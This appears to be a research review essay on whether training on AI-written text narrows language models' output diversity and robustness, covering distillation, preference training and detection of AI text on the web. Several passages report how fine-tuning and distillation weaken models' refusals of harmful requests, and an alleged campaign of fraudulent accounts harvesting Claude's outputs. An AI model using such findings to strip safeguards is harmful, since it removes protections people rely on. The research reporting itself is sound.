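If models from different companies are converging, their answers to open-ended questions should look alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between embeddings on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.

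In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". When models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver.

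Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data suppliers or contamination from synthetic data may explain the similarity, but they didn't test either cause. Companies don't publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check.

The models' answers may also be less similar than they look. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that two answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format even when their ideas differ. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. Neither team collected answers from people, many of whom would presumably also compare time to a river, so nobody can say how much narrower the models' range is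 than people's.

Their own test of the metaphor request used 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and the weaver in only 13.6%. Glaciers, candles and many others appeared less often. Much of this variety came from five models that often answered with a list of metaphors. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the example makes models look more uniform than they usually are.

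For steerability, the rare answers matter more than the common one. A model that gives "river" four times out of five can still give "glacier" if a user asks for something less obvious. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so a narrow set of default answers is weak evidence that a model is hard to steer. Narrow defaults become a problem when the model returns to them even though a user asks for something else.

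### Steering by example

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) measured that problem more directly. The researchers gave models a task description and some examples, such as one person's answers to survey questions, and tested how well the models predicted the next answer. People differ, so a model can't do this from general knowledge and has to adjust its predictions to the person in the prompt. The researchers call this in-context steerability.

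Researchers compared how well the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families learned from examples. Across 76 comparisons of accuracy, the instruction-tuned version was significantly worse in 35 and better in 7. On tasks with free-text answers, it assigned lower probability to the real answers in 117 of 144 comparisons. But on ordinary tests of ability, where the examples mainly show the format and there is one right answer, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

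The training that makes a model better at obeying instructions can also make it worse at adapting to examples. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that this training creates expectations too strong for a few examples to overcome, as in the calculation with the unusual style. Another of their hypotheses is that models are trained too much on questions that have a single answer.

A developer can apparently restore much of a model's lost range without starting again with new pretraining data. The team trained models on about 39,000 sequences from tasks with many acceptable answers, including much data on how individual people differ. They then asked for 100 answers to each of 22 requests, giving only a description, and counted the valid, distinct answers. Ordinary instruction-tuned models averaged 11.7. After the extra training, the same models averaged 33.4, close to the 36.7 averaged by base models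 given this training directly.

### AI-written text and preference training

Instruction tuning usually combines training on example text to imitate with training on preferences, so comparing base and finished models can't show which kind of training narrows the range of answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) separated the stages using Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows how much each stage changed this distance, as a percentage of the base model's.

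| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93 |

The Think version lost most of its variety when it trained on 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, leaving little for preference training to remove. The Instruct version began as the fine-tuned Think model and then trained on answers from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. This restored a median of 40% of the lost variety, although those answers were also largely AI-written. The range of sources in the AI data therefore seems to matter, not just whether such data is used.

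RL-Zero went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning, as MAI-Thinking-1 did at first, and kept nearly all of the base model's variety. But its stories won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's, while those from Think and Instruct won over 97%, which weakens the case for avoiding imitation. Some of the variety that training removes also consists of wrong answers. On a set of basic programming problems, only 38% of the lost variety was among correct answers, compared with 83% on a test of instruction following.

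Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix the loss of variety only by changing how a model is used after training, because preventing the Think models from reasoning aloud didn't make their answers more varied. But they didn't ask the models for different answers, the kind of change that worked for Schaeffer and colleagues. Their experiment also didn't include a model trained on human-written answers. Training on two million solutions by two human mathematicians might have narrowed the model's answers just as much.

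In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the same questions with answers from people, from Llama alone, or from four models by different developers. They measured how predictable the fine-tuned models' answers were to the original model, using perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the average perplexity was 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on its own answers, 1.38 after training on the four models' answers and 2.68 after training on human answers. Perplexity also varied far more from one answer to the next for the model trained on human answers.

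This is the clearest evidence that human answers widen a model's range, but it has limits. The human answers were about a third as long as the AI ones, and high perplexity can mean that a style is unfamiliar to the original model without being more varied. The models had also already been instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't show what effect human data has in pretraining.

The other two results suggest a drawback to training only on answers from a developer's own models. Training on answers from several developers' models slightly widened the range of answers, while training on the model's own answers narrowed it. The model trained on several sources was also better at predicting human text. Microsoft AI bans third-party distillation, so it can't get variety this way, though its three specialists may differ enough to provide some.

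Supervised fine-tuning need not narrow a model's range of answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can bring a model's variety closer to that of the target data, making an overly uniform model more varied and an overly erratic one less erratic. Training on varied answers should therefore help prevent narrowing, whether people or AI wrote them.

Preference training is different because it can narrow a model even if every judgement comes from a person. A common form of it maximises reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best solution gives each answer $y$ a probability

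$$p(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model's probability and $r$ is the reward. Suppose the model starts by giving two answers equal probability, and people prefer the first in 60% of comparisons. In the usual model of preferences, the difference in reward is $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. With $\beta=0.1$, the first answer becomes $1.5^{10}\approx58$ times as likely as the second, so the model gives it 98% of the time. A mild majority preference has almost eliminated an answer that 40% of people liked better.

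Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human feedback narrowed the range of answers, because a single reward amplified the majority's preference until it almost completely dominated. Their own experiment can't confirm this for human judgements, because GPT models supplied some of the preferences used to train the Instruct version. A reward model can add to the problem if it gives different scores to answers that people like equally, because training will then favour one of them for no good reason. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that the judgements of reward models and AI judges matched people's less closely when the answers were of similar quality.

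Microsoft AI trained its reward model on human preferences alone, so its policy on AI-written text offers no protection here. Its efforts to keep entropy up during reinforcement learning probably help more, and a developer that trains on synthetic data could do the same.

These experiments don't show whether human-written data makes a model easier to steer. Schaffelder and Gatt varied who wrote the answers but didn't test how well instructions or edits to activations could steer the resulting models. Sorensen and colleagues tested steering by example but didn't vary who wrote the training data. A wider range of answers would not be enough to show that a model is easier to steer. Sorensen and colleagues' base models gave varied answers, but when the models had only a description of the task, fewer than 20% of those answers were valid.

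## Does AI-generated data make models fail more on new inputs and attacks?

A model with a narrow range of answers can still be reliable if those answers are good. Microsoft AI argues against imitation partly because it predicts that imitators will adapt badly to new situations. The evidence differs by type of robustness. Training on AI-written answers often preserves a model's existing abilities better than training on human-written ones. However, distilled reasoning models often refuse fewer harmful requests than comparable chat models, although copying a teacher model is only one possible cause.

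### Imitating ChatGPT's style

In 2023, several developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

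The results were very different on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The largest LLaMA model scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitation models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model trained on the most imitation data also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for plain LLaMA. That model's tone was authoritative in 98% of answers, up from 57%, which may have persuaded workers who didn't check the facts.

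Imitation worked much better when the training data resembled the test. After training on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, the same LLaMA model scored 27. This supports the worry that imitation models do well only on familiar kinds of question, but it doesn't show that human answers would have worked better. One of the team's data sources had both human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, but the team trained only on ChatGPT's. The team blames imitation's poor results on weak base models and too little data, roughly a thousandth of what pretraining uses. Both problems would also limit training on human answers.

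Distilled models have since become far more capable. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) notes that models distilled from leading reasoning models can do well in mathematics and coding at a fraction of the usual training cost. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that distillation followed by reinforcement learning gives the best results. These models are trained to imitate long worked solutions in the subjects they are tested on, and they start from stronger base models than LLaMA. The 2023 result is therefore out of date as a general claim about ability, but it still suggests that skill in one subject may not carry over to others.

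Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, asked models about news from August to December 2025, after every model's training data ended. Declining to answer was usually the right response, since the ordinary instruction-tuned models answered only about 5% of the questions correctly. Those models declined 24.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the distilled reasoning models, so the distilled models were more likely to guess.

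### Fine-tuning on a model's own answers

Fine-tuning a model for one task on AI-written answers preserves its other abilities better than using human-written ones, according to Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on programming or mathematics problems, using three kinds of answer: the human solution in the dataset, the model's rephrasing of that solution, and answers the model wrote itself. For the last kind, the model wrote up to 32 answers per problem, and the team kept those that agreed with the human solution. The table shows the average change in the models' scores on four other tasks, as a percentage of the original scores.

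| Model and training subject | Human answers | Rephrased answers | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, programming | −38.2 | −3.2 | −8.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, mathematics | −36.7 | −14.1 | −1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, programming | −34.7 | −5.3 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | −14.1 | −1.1 | +0.3 |

Human answers even hurt the skill the training was meant to improve. Llama's mathematics score fell by 17.8% after training on human solutions and rose by 9.6% after training on its own. The pattern didn't hold when Mistral 7B trained on programming. Its scores on the other tasks rose by about 5% on average with human answers and fell by about 1% with its own.

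Wu and colleagues trace the difference to tokens that the model finds improbable. In one of their examples, a human solution begins "Denote the roots", while Llama's own begins with "Let". Suppose the model gives "Denote" a probability of 0.02 and "Let" a probability of 0.8. The losses on these two words are

$$-\ln 0.02\approx 3.91\qquad\text{and}\qquad -\ln 0.8\approx 0.22.$$

The slope is −0.98 for the human word's logit and −0.2 for the model's word, calculated as in the tea example. The human word's slope is almost five times as steep, although both openings mean the same thing. If three more tokens follow with a probability of 0.9 each, "Denote" accounts for 93% of the loss on the human version. The perplexity of the four tokens is 2.9 for the human version and 1.1 for the model's own. In the programming data, Wu and colleagues measured average perplexities of 4.83 for human answers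 and 1.16 for Llama's own.

Each training update changes weights that the model also needs for other tasks. Fine-tuning Llama on programming moved its weights 17.75 units from their starting point when it trained on human answers, and 6.53 units when it trained on its own. The size of the change can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemma's weights moved about as far with rephrased answers as with human ones, yet it lost far less of its other abilities with the rephrased answers.

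To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues kept the human answers but excluded from the loss every token the model gave a probability below 40%. This removed about 24% of the tokens in Gemma's programming data, and the average change in scores on other tasks went from −38.2% to +0.4%. When they excluded a random quarter of the tokens instead, those scores still fell by 8.6%. The improbable tokens therefore matter most, but the large benefit of random removal suggests that the original training was also too aggressive. With a learning rate 200 times lower, training on human answers reduced Llama's scores on other tasks by only 1.6%. As in the experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, the learning rate can matter more than who wrote the text.

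A developer committed to human data could therefore get most of this benefit by lowering the learning rate or skipping improbable tokens. Familiar answers can also come from models other than the developer's own. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) found that models assigned lower perplexity to answers from other language models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, than to human answers. Models trained on those answers also performed better than models trained on human ones.

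Training only on familiar text may limit the variety of a model's answers. Unfamiliar wording disrupts a model's other skills, but it may also be what widened Llama's range of answers in Schaffelder and Gatt's experiment.

These results concern the loss of old abilities during further training, not resistance to attack. Training on human-written programming answers cut Gemma's scores on other tasks by more than a third, but hardly changed how often it refused harmful requests (98.5% before, 98.8% after).

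### Refusals in distilled reasoning models

Several studies have found that distilled reasoning models are less safe than chat models from the same families. Kini and colleagues found that the chat models gave no harmful answer to 80% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the distilled models. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the original model on every safety test.

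Results on other measures of trustworthiness were mixed. In Kini and colleagues' tests, distilled models gave stereotyped answers to neutral prompts 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the chat models. But they protected personal data better. When the prompt included examples of refusing to disclose such data, they leaked it in 5.1% of cases, compared with 22.4% for the chat models.

Comparisons with chat models probably overstate how much safety distillation removes. DeepSeek built most of its distilled models from base or mathematics models, which had not had the corresponding chat models' safety training, so distillation could not have removed refusals learned from it. Models trained with reinforcement learning aren't a clean comparison either. Kini and colleagues found even more stereotyping in these models (14.4%), but at least one of them, DeepScaleR, had started from a distilled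 DeepSeek model.

The teacher alone doesn't determine how safe a student is. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested six students of R1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was generally the best at refusing and at avoiding harm. The largest student, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, was the worst at handling questions it should refuse, while the smallest gave the most harmful replies. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tested reasoning models, including distilled models and models trained with reinforcement learning, and found that some were well protected and others highly vulnerable.

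Distillation might still make refusals shallower. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the first sentence of reasoning strongly influenced whether a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama refused, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reached its decision more gradually. The paper suggests that a student model may learn what careful reasoning looks like without learning to use it to decide. The two models differ in many other ways, so this remains a hypothesis.

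### Separating distillation from fine-tuning

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They started with three small chat models that already refused most harmful requests and trained two versions of each on the same harmless instructions. One version learned only from the dataset's reference answers, while the other also learned from the token probabilities of a larger model in the same family. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer in two tests.

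| Student and test | Before training | Reference answers only | Reference answers and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals in every row. Adding a teacher clearly weakened them further for Llama and Gemma on HarmBench, but made little difference in the other four rows. Much of the weakening therefore came from fine-tuning on harmless examples, with or without a teacher.

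The format of the training examples also had a large effect. The results above come from training in each model's chat format, which uses markers to show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. When Budathoki and colleagues removed these markers during distillation but kept them in testing, Gemma's failure rate on SORRY-Bench rose only to 19.2%, instead of 51.4%. They suspect that a model learns to associate the markers with refusing, and that training on thousands of harmless chats weakens the association. Removing the markers also reduced the benefit of training, with Gemma scoring 23.6 on ordinary instructions instead of 30.2.

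Fine-tuning on harmless, human-curated data can also weaken a model's refusals, according to earlier evidence cited in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026). In the paper's own experiment, student models became less safe after training on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, which itself failed in only 3.1% of tests. The paper suggests that students may magnify a teacher's small faults, but fine-tuning itself could also have contributed to the decline.

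### Using distillation to add safety

A developer can also use distillation to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but the student learned from its safety behaviour without copying this fault. Choosing a teacher is difficult, however. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that larger or more capable teachers didn't always produce safer students.

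Training a model on its own text may better preserve its other abilities. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained reasoning models on safety examples they had generated themselves, and the models kept their reasoning ability. When two models of similar size trained on each other's examples instead, one became 25.3% safer, but both got worse at reasoning. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that familiar text does less damage.

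The improvement sometimes extends to new situations. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) examines small agents that break a rule after seeing an earlier case handled correctly. After distillation, the agents followed the rules in nearly all new cases of the kinds they had trained on. For three of the four models tested, distillation also worked on kinds of cases left out of training.

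### Anthropic's claim about lost safeguards

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It argued that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and therefore threaten national security.

Anthropic competes with all three companies and used the case to argue for chip export controls, so it has an interest in the claim. It also published no safety measurements of the models. Results for DeepSeek's distilled models can't substitute for such measurements, because those models learned from R1, DeepSeek's own model.

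The claim that distillation removes safeguards is plausible if the copied text contains few refusals. Anthropic says the campaigns mainly sought reasoning, coding and tool use, and a student trained on successful coding sessions has no examples of Claude declining a dangerous request. But imitation can also pass safeguards on. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on a broad sample of ChatGPT's conversations became less toxic as they copied its refusals. A developer can also add its own safety training after distillation, so the copied answers alone don't determine what the student refuses.

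### Removing knowledge through distillation

Developers sometimes want a model to lose an ability, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon. Unlearning methods usually train the finished model to stop displaying the ability, but much of the underlying knowledge stays in the weights, and a small amount of further training can bring it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) reports that the knowledge is much harder to restore after distillation, which trains a new network to match the unlearned model's outputs.

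They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then used unlearning to suppress its Korean. They then trained a student network with random starting weights to match the suppressed model's token probabilities. When they trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the suppressed model quickly recovered its Korean, while the student learned it much more slowly. In some cases the student was almost as slow as a model that had never seen Korean.

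Fresh weights matter because a model can retain knowledge that its outputs no longer show. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the original bilingual model to imitate an English-only model until their outputs were nearly identical. The bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly, whereas a randomly initialised network trained to the same outputs did not. A student with fresh weights learns only what the teacher's outputs convey, which also fits the evidence that hidden traits pass most easily between models with shared starting weights.

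Training a fresh student is expensive, so the team also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model. If $\theta_s$ stands for that model's weights and $N$ for random noise, the student starts from

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_s+\alpha\beta N.$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, the student keeps 40% of each weight's value, with a little noise added. A larger $\alpha$ makes the knowledge harder to restore but requires more training to repair the model. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much compute. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

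The results were weaker on a more realistic task. When the team removed weapons-related knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, the knowledge became harder to restore, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining did.

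The experiment is stronger evidence for distillation than for AI-written text, because in the language test the student trained on ordinary web pages and its teacher supplied only probabilities. A developer that avoids distillation could get similar protection by filtering out dangerous material before pretraining, if it could find all of that material. Both approaches protect against someone who retrains the model to recover missing knowledge, but not against jailbreaks that exploit the knowledge that remains.

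## Can a training set still be kept free of AI text?

As with dangerous material, developers can keep AI-written text out of pretraining only if they can find it, and the web now contains a lot of it.

### AI text on the web

The most thorough estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2019 and 2026. They estimate that in August 2026, AI had written or edited text on about 24% of all pages and 32.8% of pages entirely in English. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of text, and Common Crawl leaves out much of social media.

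The team ran a free detector, open Pangram, on every page and corrected for its mistakes. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, and nearly all of those flags are false positives because pages from that period contain almost no AI text. To measure how much AI text the detector misses, the team tested it on text known to come from language models. It caught 72% of the AI text in RAID, a benchmark covering many models. The team also ran a second detector on pages containing English, but it did little better than chance in their statistical model, so the estimate depends mainly on open Pangram.

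At the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, got a much lower figure with the same detector. They found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages in July 2026. Unlike Visokay and colleagues, they didn't correct for missed AI text, but that can't explain the whole gap. If the detector catches 72% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human pages, the corrected share is

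$$\frac{0.10-0.01}{0.72-0.01}\approx 0.13.$$

Visokay and colleagues found that 58% of archived pages had enough text to count. Even if all the AI text were on those longer pages, it would make up only about 22% of them. The detector's threshold may explain the rest of the difference. According to Pew Research Center's methodology notes, its threshold flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so it was stricter and probably missed more AI text. Visokay and colleagues' range for English-only pages, 32.2% to 33.4%, is far too narrow to reflect how much the estimate depends on the method.

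New text has a higher AI share than the web as a whole. In Pew's sample, 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship, though only 10–15% of pages carry a date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports about the same share among websites newly published by mid-2025. The researchers ran a commercial version of Pangram on monthly samples from the Internet Archive, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

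*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite, estimates that AI has written about half of new English articles since early 2025. Graphite averaged the results of three detectors on 55,400 articles, and each detector wrongly flagged less than 2% of those from before ChatGPT. Graphite didn't test how well the detectors catch AI drafts that people have edited. Search Engine Journal attributes most of the difference between Graphite's figure and Pew's to their different samples, because people use AI more for articles than for forums or category pages. It also notes that these estimates all rely on Pangram to some extent, so they may share its errors.

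### AI-written code

*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimates the share of AI-written code on GitHub, using a classifier trained on human-written Python functions from 2018 and AI-written counterparts. According to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), the study covered 170,000 developers and found that AI wrote 29–30% of the Python functions that US contributors produced at the end of 2024. The share was 28% for the most experienced developers and 41% for newcomers to GitHub. These figures cover one programming language and are nearly two years old, so they are a poor guide to the current share.

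Code matters especially for MAI-Thinking-1 because it made up more than half of the pretraining data, and Microsoft collected it up to June 2025. Microsoft AI describes filters that recognise files generated by ordinary software tools, partly by their names and locations, but it doesn't describe a detector for code written by language models. Much of the code on GitHub predates such models, so AI probably wrote a much smaller share of the whole collection than of the new code.

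### Microsoft's filter for web pages

Microsoft AI collected about 1.2 trillion web pages with its own crawler and removed a third of them for reasons such as adult content and piracy. It also scored pages with an in-house AI-text detector, had people inspect the results to identify websites with extensive AI-written content, and removed those sites entirely. The company doesn't report the detector's error rates or how much text this step removed.

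Judging whole websites makes some decisions much easier. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. It would flag about 5 pages on a site with 100 human pages and about 90 on a site with 100 AI pages, so the two sites are easy to tell apart. A site with 20 AI pages and 80 human ones is harder, because the developer must either keep the AI pages or lose the human ones.

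Wikipedia contains both human and AI-written text, but few developers would remove it from a training set. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) estimates that 4.4% of English articles created in August 2024 contained significant AI-written text. Those articles are a tiny part of the encyclopedia, but a filter that keeps or removes whole domains would keep them all along with the rest of Wikipedia.

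Small websites are also hard to screen for AI text. Visokay and colleagues grouped domains by how well connected they are through links from other sites. The two least connected groups contain 99% of domains, or tens of millions of sites, and account for about 79% of the growth in AI text since 2021. Most of these sites have few pages, so the detector has less evidence about each one, and there are too many for people to inspect them all. Microsoft AI's quality filter, which removes the lowest-scoring 70% of general English web pages, may remove much of the remaining AI text, although fluent AI text could score well.

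### How much AI text a detector leaves

Microsoft's web page data runs to September 2025. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that about 16% of all pages and 23% of English-only pages contained AI text by then.

Take 1,000 pages, of which 200 are AI-written. A detector that catches 90% of them removes 180 and leaves 20. If it also removes 5% of the 800 human pages, 760 remain. AI-written pages are then 20 out of 780, or 2.6%. In general, if $p$ is the AI share before filtering, $s$ the share of AI pages that the detector catches and $f$ the share of human pages it wrongly removes, the AI share afterwards is

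$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The table applies this formula to the error rates from Visokay and colleagues. They also tested Pangram 4, a commercial detector. On RAID, it missed 4% of the texts that open Pangram caught and 36% of those that open Pangram missed, so it caught about 87% overall. It flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022.

| Pages and detector | AI share before | AI pages caught | Human pages removed | AI share after |
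|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 20% | 90% | 5% | 2.6% |
| English-only, open Pangram | 32.8% | 72% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| English-only, Pangram 4 | 32.8% | 87% | 0.01% | 6.0% |
| Bilingual, open Pangram | 20.2% | 72% | 28.5% | 9.0% |

These results are approximate because much of the text in RAID comes from models of around 2023, and detectors may do better or worse on text from newer models. Detection is also weaker in other languages. On a multilingual benchmark, open Pangram caught 36% of AI text and Pangram 4 caught 71%.

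Even a small remaining share of AI text can be a lot of text. General web pages made up 14.9% of Microsoft's 30 trillion pretraining tokens, and 2.6% of those pages would be about 115 billion tokens. Dohmatob and colleagues' theory suggests that even a 1% share can limit the benefit of adding more data. But most of this text would be ordinary web content, unlike the synthetic documents developers design to change a model's behaviour.

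### Human writing that a filter removes

In the worked example, 40 of the 220 pages removed are human-written. When open Pangram is used on bilingual pages, which contain English and at least one other language, about 61% of the pages removed are human-written. The false positives in Visokay and colleagues' sample clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates trigger some of them. Pangram 4's results on old pages show that a better detector can avoid nearly all of these mistakes.

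Detectors could plausibly mistake non-native English for AI text. Some detectors check for text that a language model can easily predict, and people writing in a second language may rely on common words and simple sentences. The bilingual result isn't evidence of this mistake, because it concerns pages in two languages, regardless of who wrote them.

Some of these writers also ask a language model to correct their grammar. A detector that works as intended may flag the result as AI-edited, and the developer then has to decide whether to count the text as human. Removing it would discard the writer's own facts and arguments along with the model's corrections. It would also leave the model being trained with fewer examples of how these people write, and so with less of the variety that makes human text attractive.

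### Older web pages and licensed books

A developer can avoid most of these errors by using old text. Common Crawl keeps its past snapshots, and a page saved in 2021 can't contain text from ChatGPT. The snapshot's date is more reliable than the page's own date, which is usually missing. Earlier models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 did produce some web text, but probably very little, given Pangram 4's two flags.

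The drawback is that the model learns nothing about later events, laws or programming tools, and this gap grows every year. The developer could fill part of it with recent text from websites with little AI text. In August 2026, about 6% of pages on .gov and .edu sites contained AI text, compared with 29.5% on .com sites. The detector in the worked example would reduce that 6% to about 0.7%. Government and university pages cover a limited range of subjects and styles, though, so they can't replace the rest of the web.

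Publishers can take responsibility for the books and journals they license, but a licence doesn't establish how the author wrote a text. Microsoft's licensed books and journals date up to March 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Microsoft AI describes correcting scanning errors, removing duplicates and labelling these texts for quality, but mentions an AI-text detector only for web pages. It therefore seems to rely largely on its choice of suppliers to keep AI text out of recent books.

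### Models trained on historical text

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on much older writing. Its training set has 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. That is less than 1% of what Microsoft used. The team thinks it could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

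Even this corpus contains some later text. An earlier version of Talkie with 7 billion parameters could name the US president in 1936, and the current one has information about the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such text can get in through wrong dates or through modern introductions to old books. In *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, Constantin (2026), a hobbyist, wanted to date every book in Project Gutenberg, a large free library, but could be certain of the year for only 5,300.

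Scanning errors also make historical text less useful. With the same compute, models trained on text from conventional scanning software performed only 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI systems transcribe more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems tend to insert modern facts, so using them to recover human text can add AI-written text to it.

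Modern models also helped turn Talkie into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned it on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then gave it synthetic prompts, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers, and trained it to prefer the better ones. Claude's average rating of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned Talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They say they avoided "modern chat transcripts", which is hard to reconcile with this last step.

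The AI judge affected Talkie's style as well as how well it followed instructions. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles, the list-based articles common on today's web. It presumably picked this up from the judge's scores, since its pretraining text was almost all from before 1931. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that AI feedback inevitably makes Talkie's behaviour less true to its period, and they hope to use their own historical models as judges in future. A model pretrained only on human text can therefore still pick up the habits of modern AI in later training.

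Talkie is useful for testing how far a model can go beyond its training data. Levine and colleagues gave historical models a few Python functions as examples, and the models wrote some correct one-line programs, although their training text predates digital computers. They also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on web text, with the same design and compute. Talkie did worse than its twin on average, but about as well on basic language and number tasks. Leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the average gap.

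This comparison can't show what AI-written text does to a model, because people presumably wrote most of the twin's web text too. The two sets of human writing also differ in age, subject matter and scanning quality. If Talkie proved easier to steer than a current commercial model, the cause could be any of these differences or Talkie's much smaller size.

Microsoft AI's report lacks a controlled comparison between a model trained only on human text and one whose training text has been partly rewritten by AI. Web pages from before 2022 would be a better basis for that comparison than recent ones. Even after filtering, recent pages would include some AI text, and the filter would have removed some human writing.
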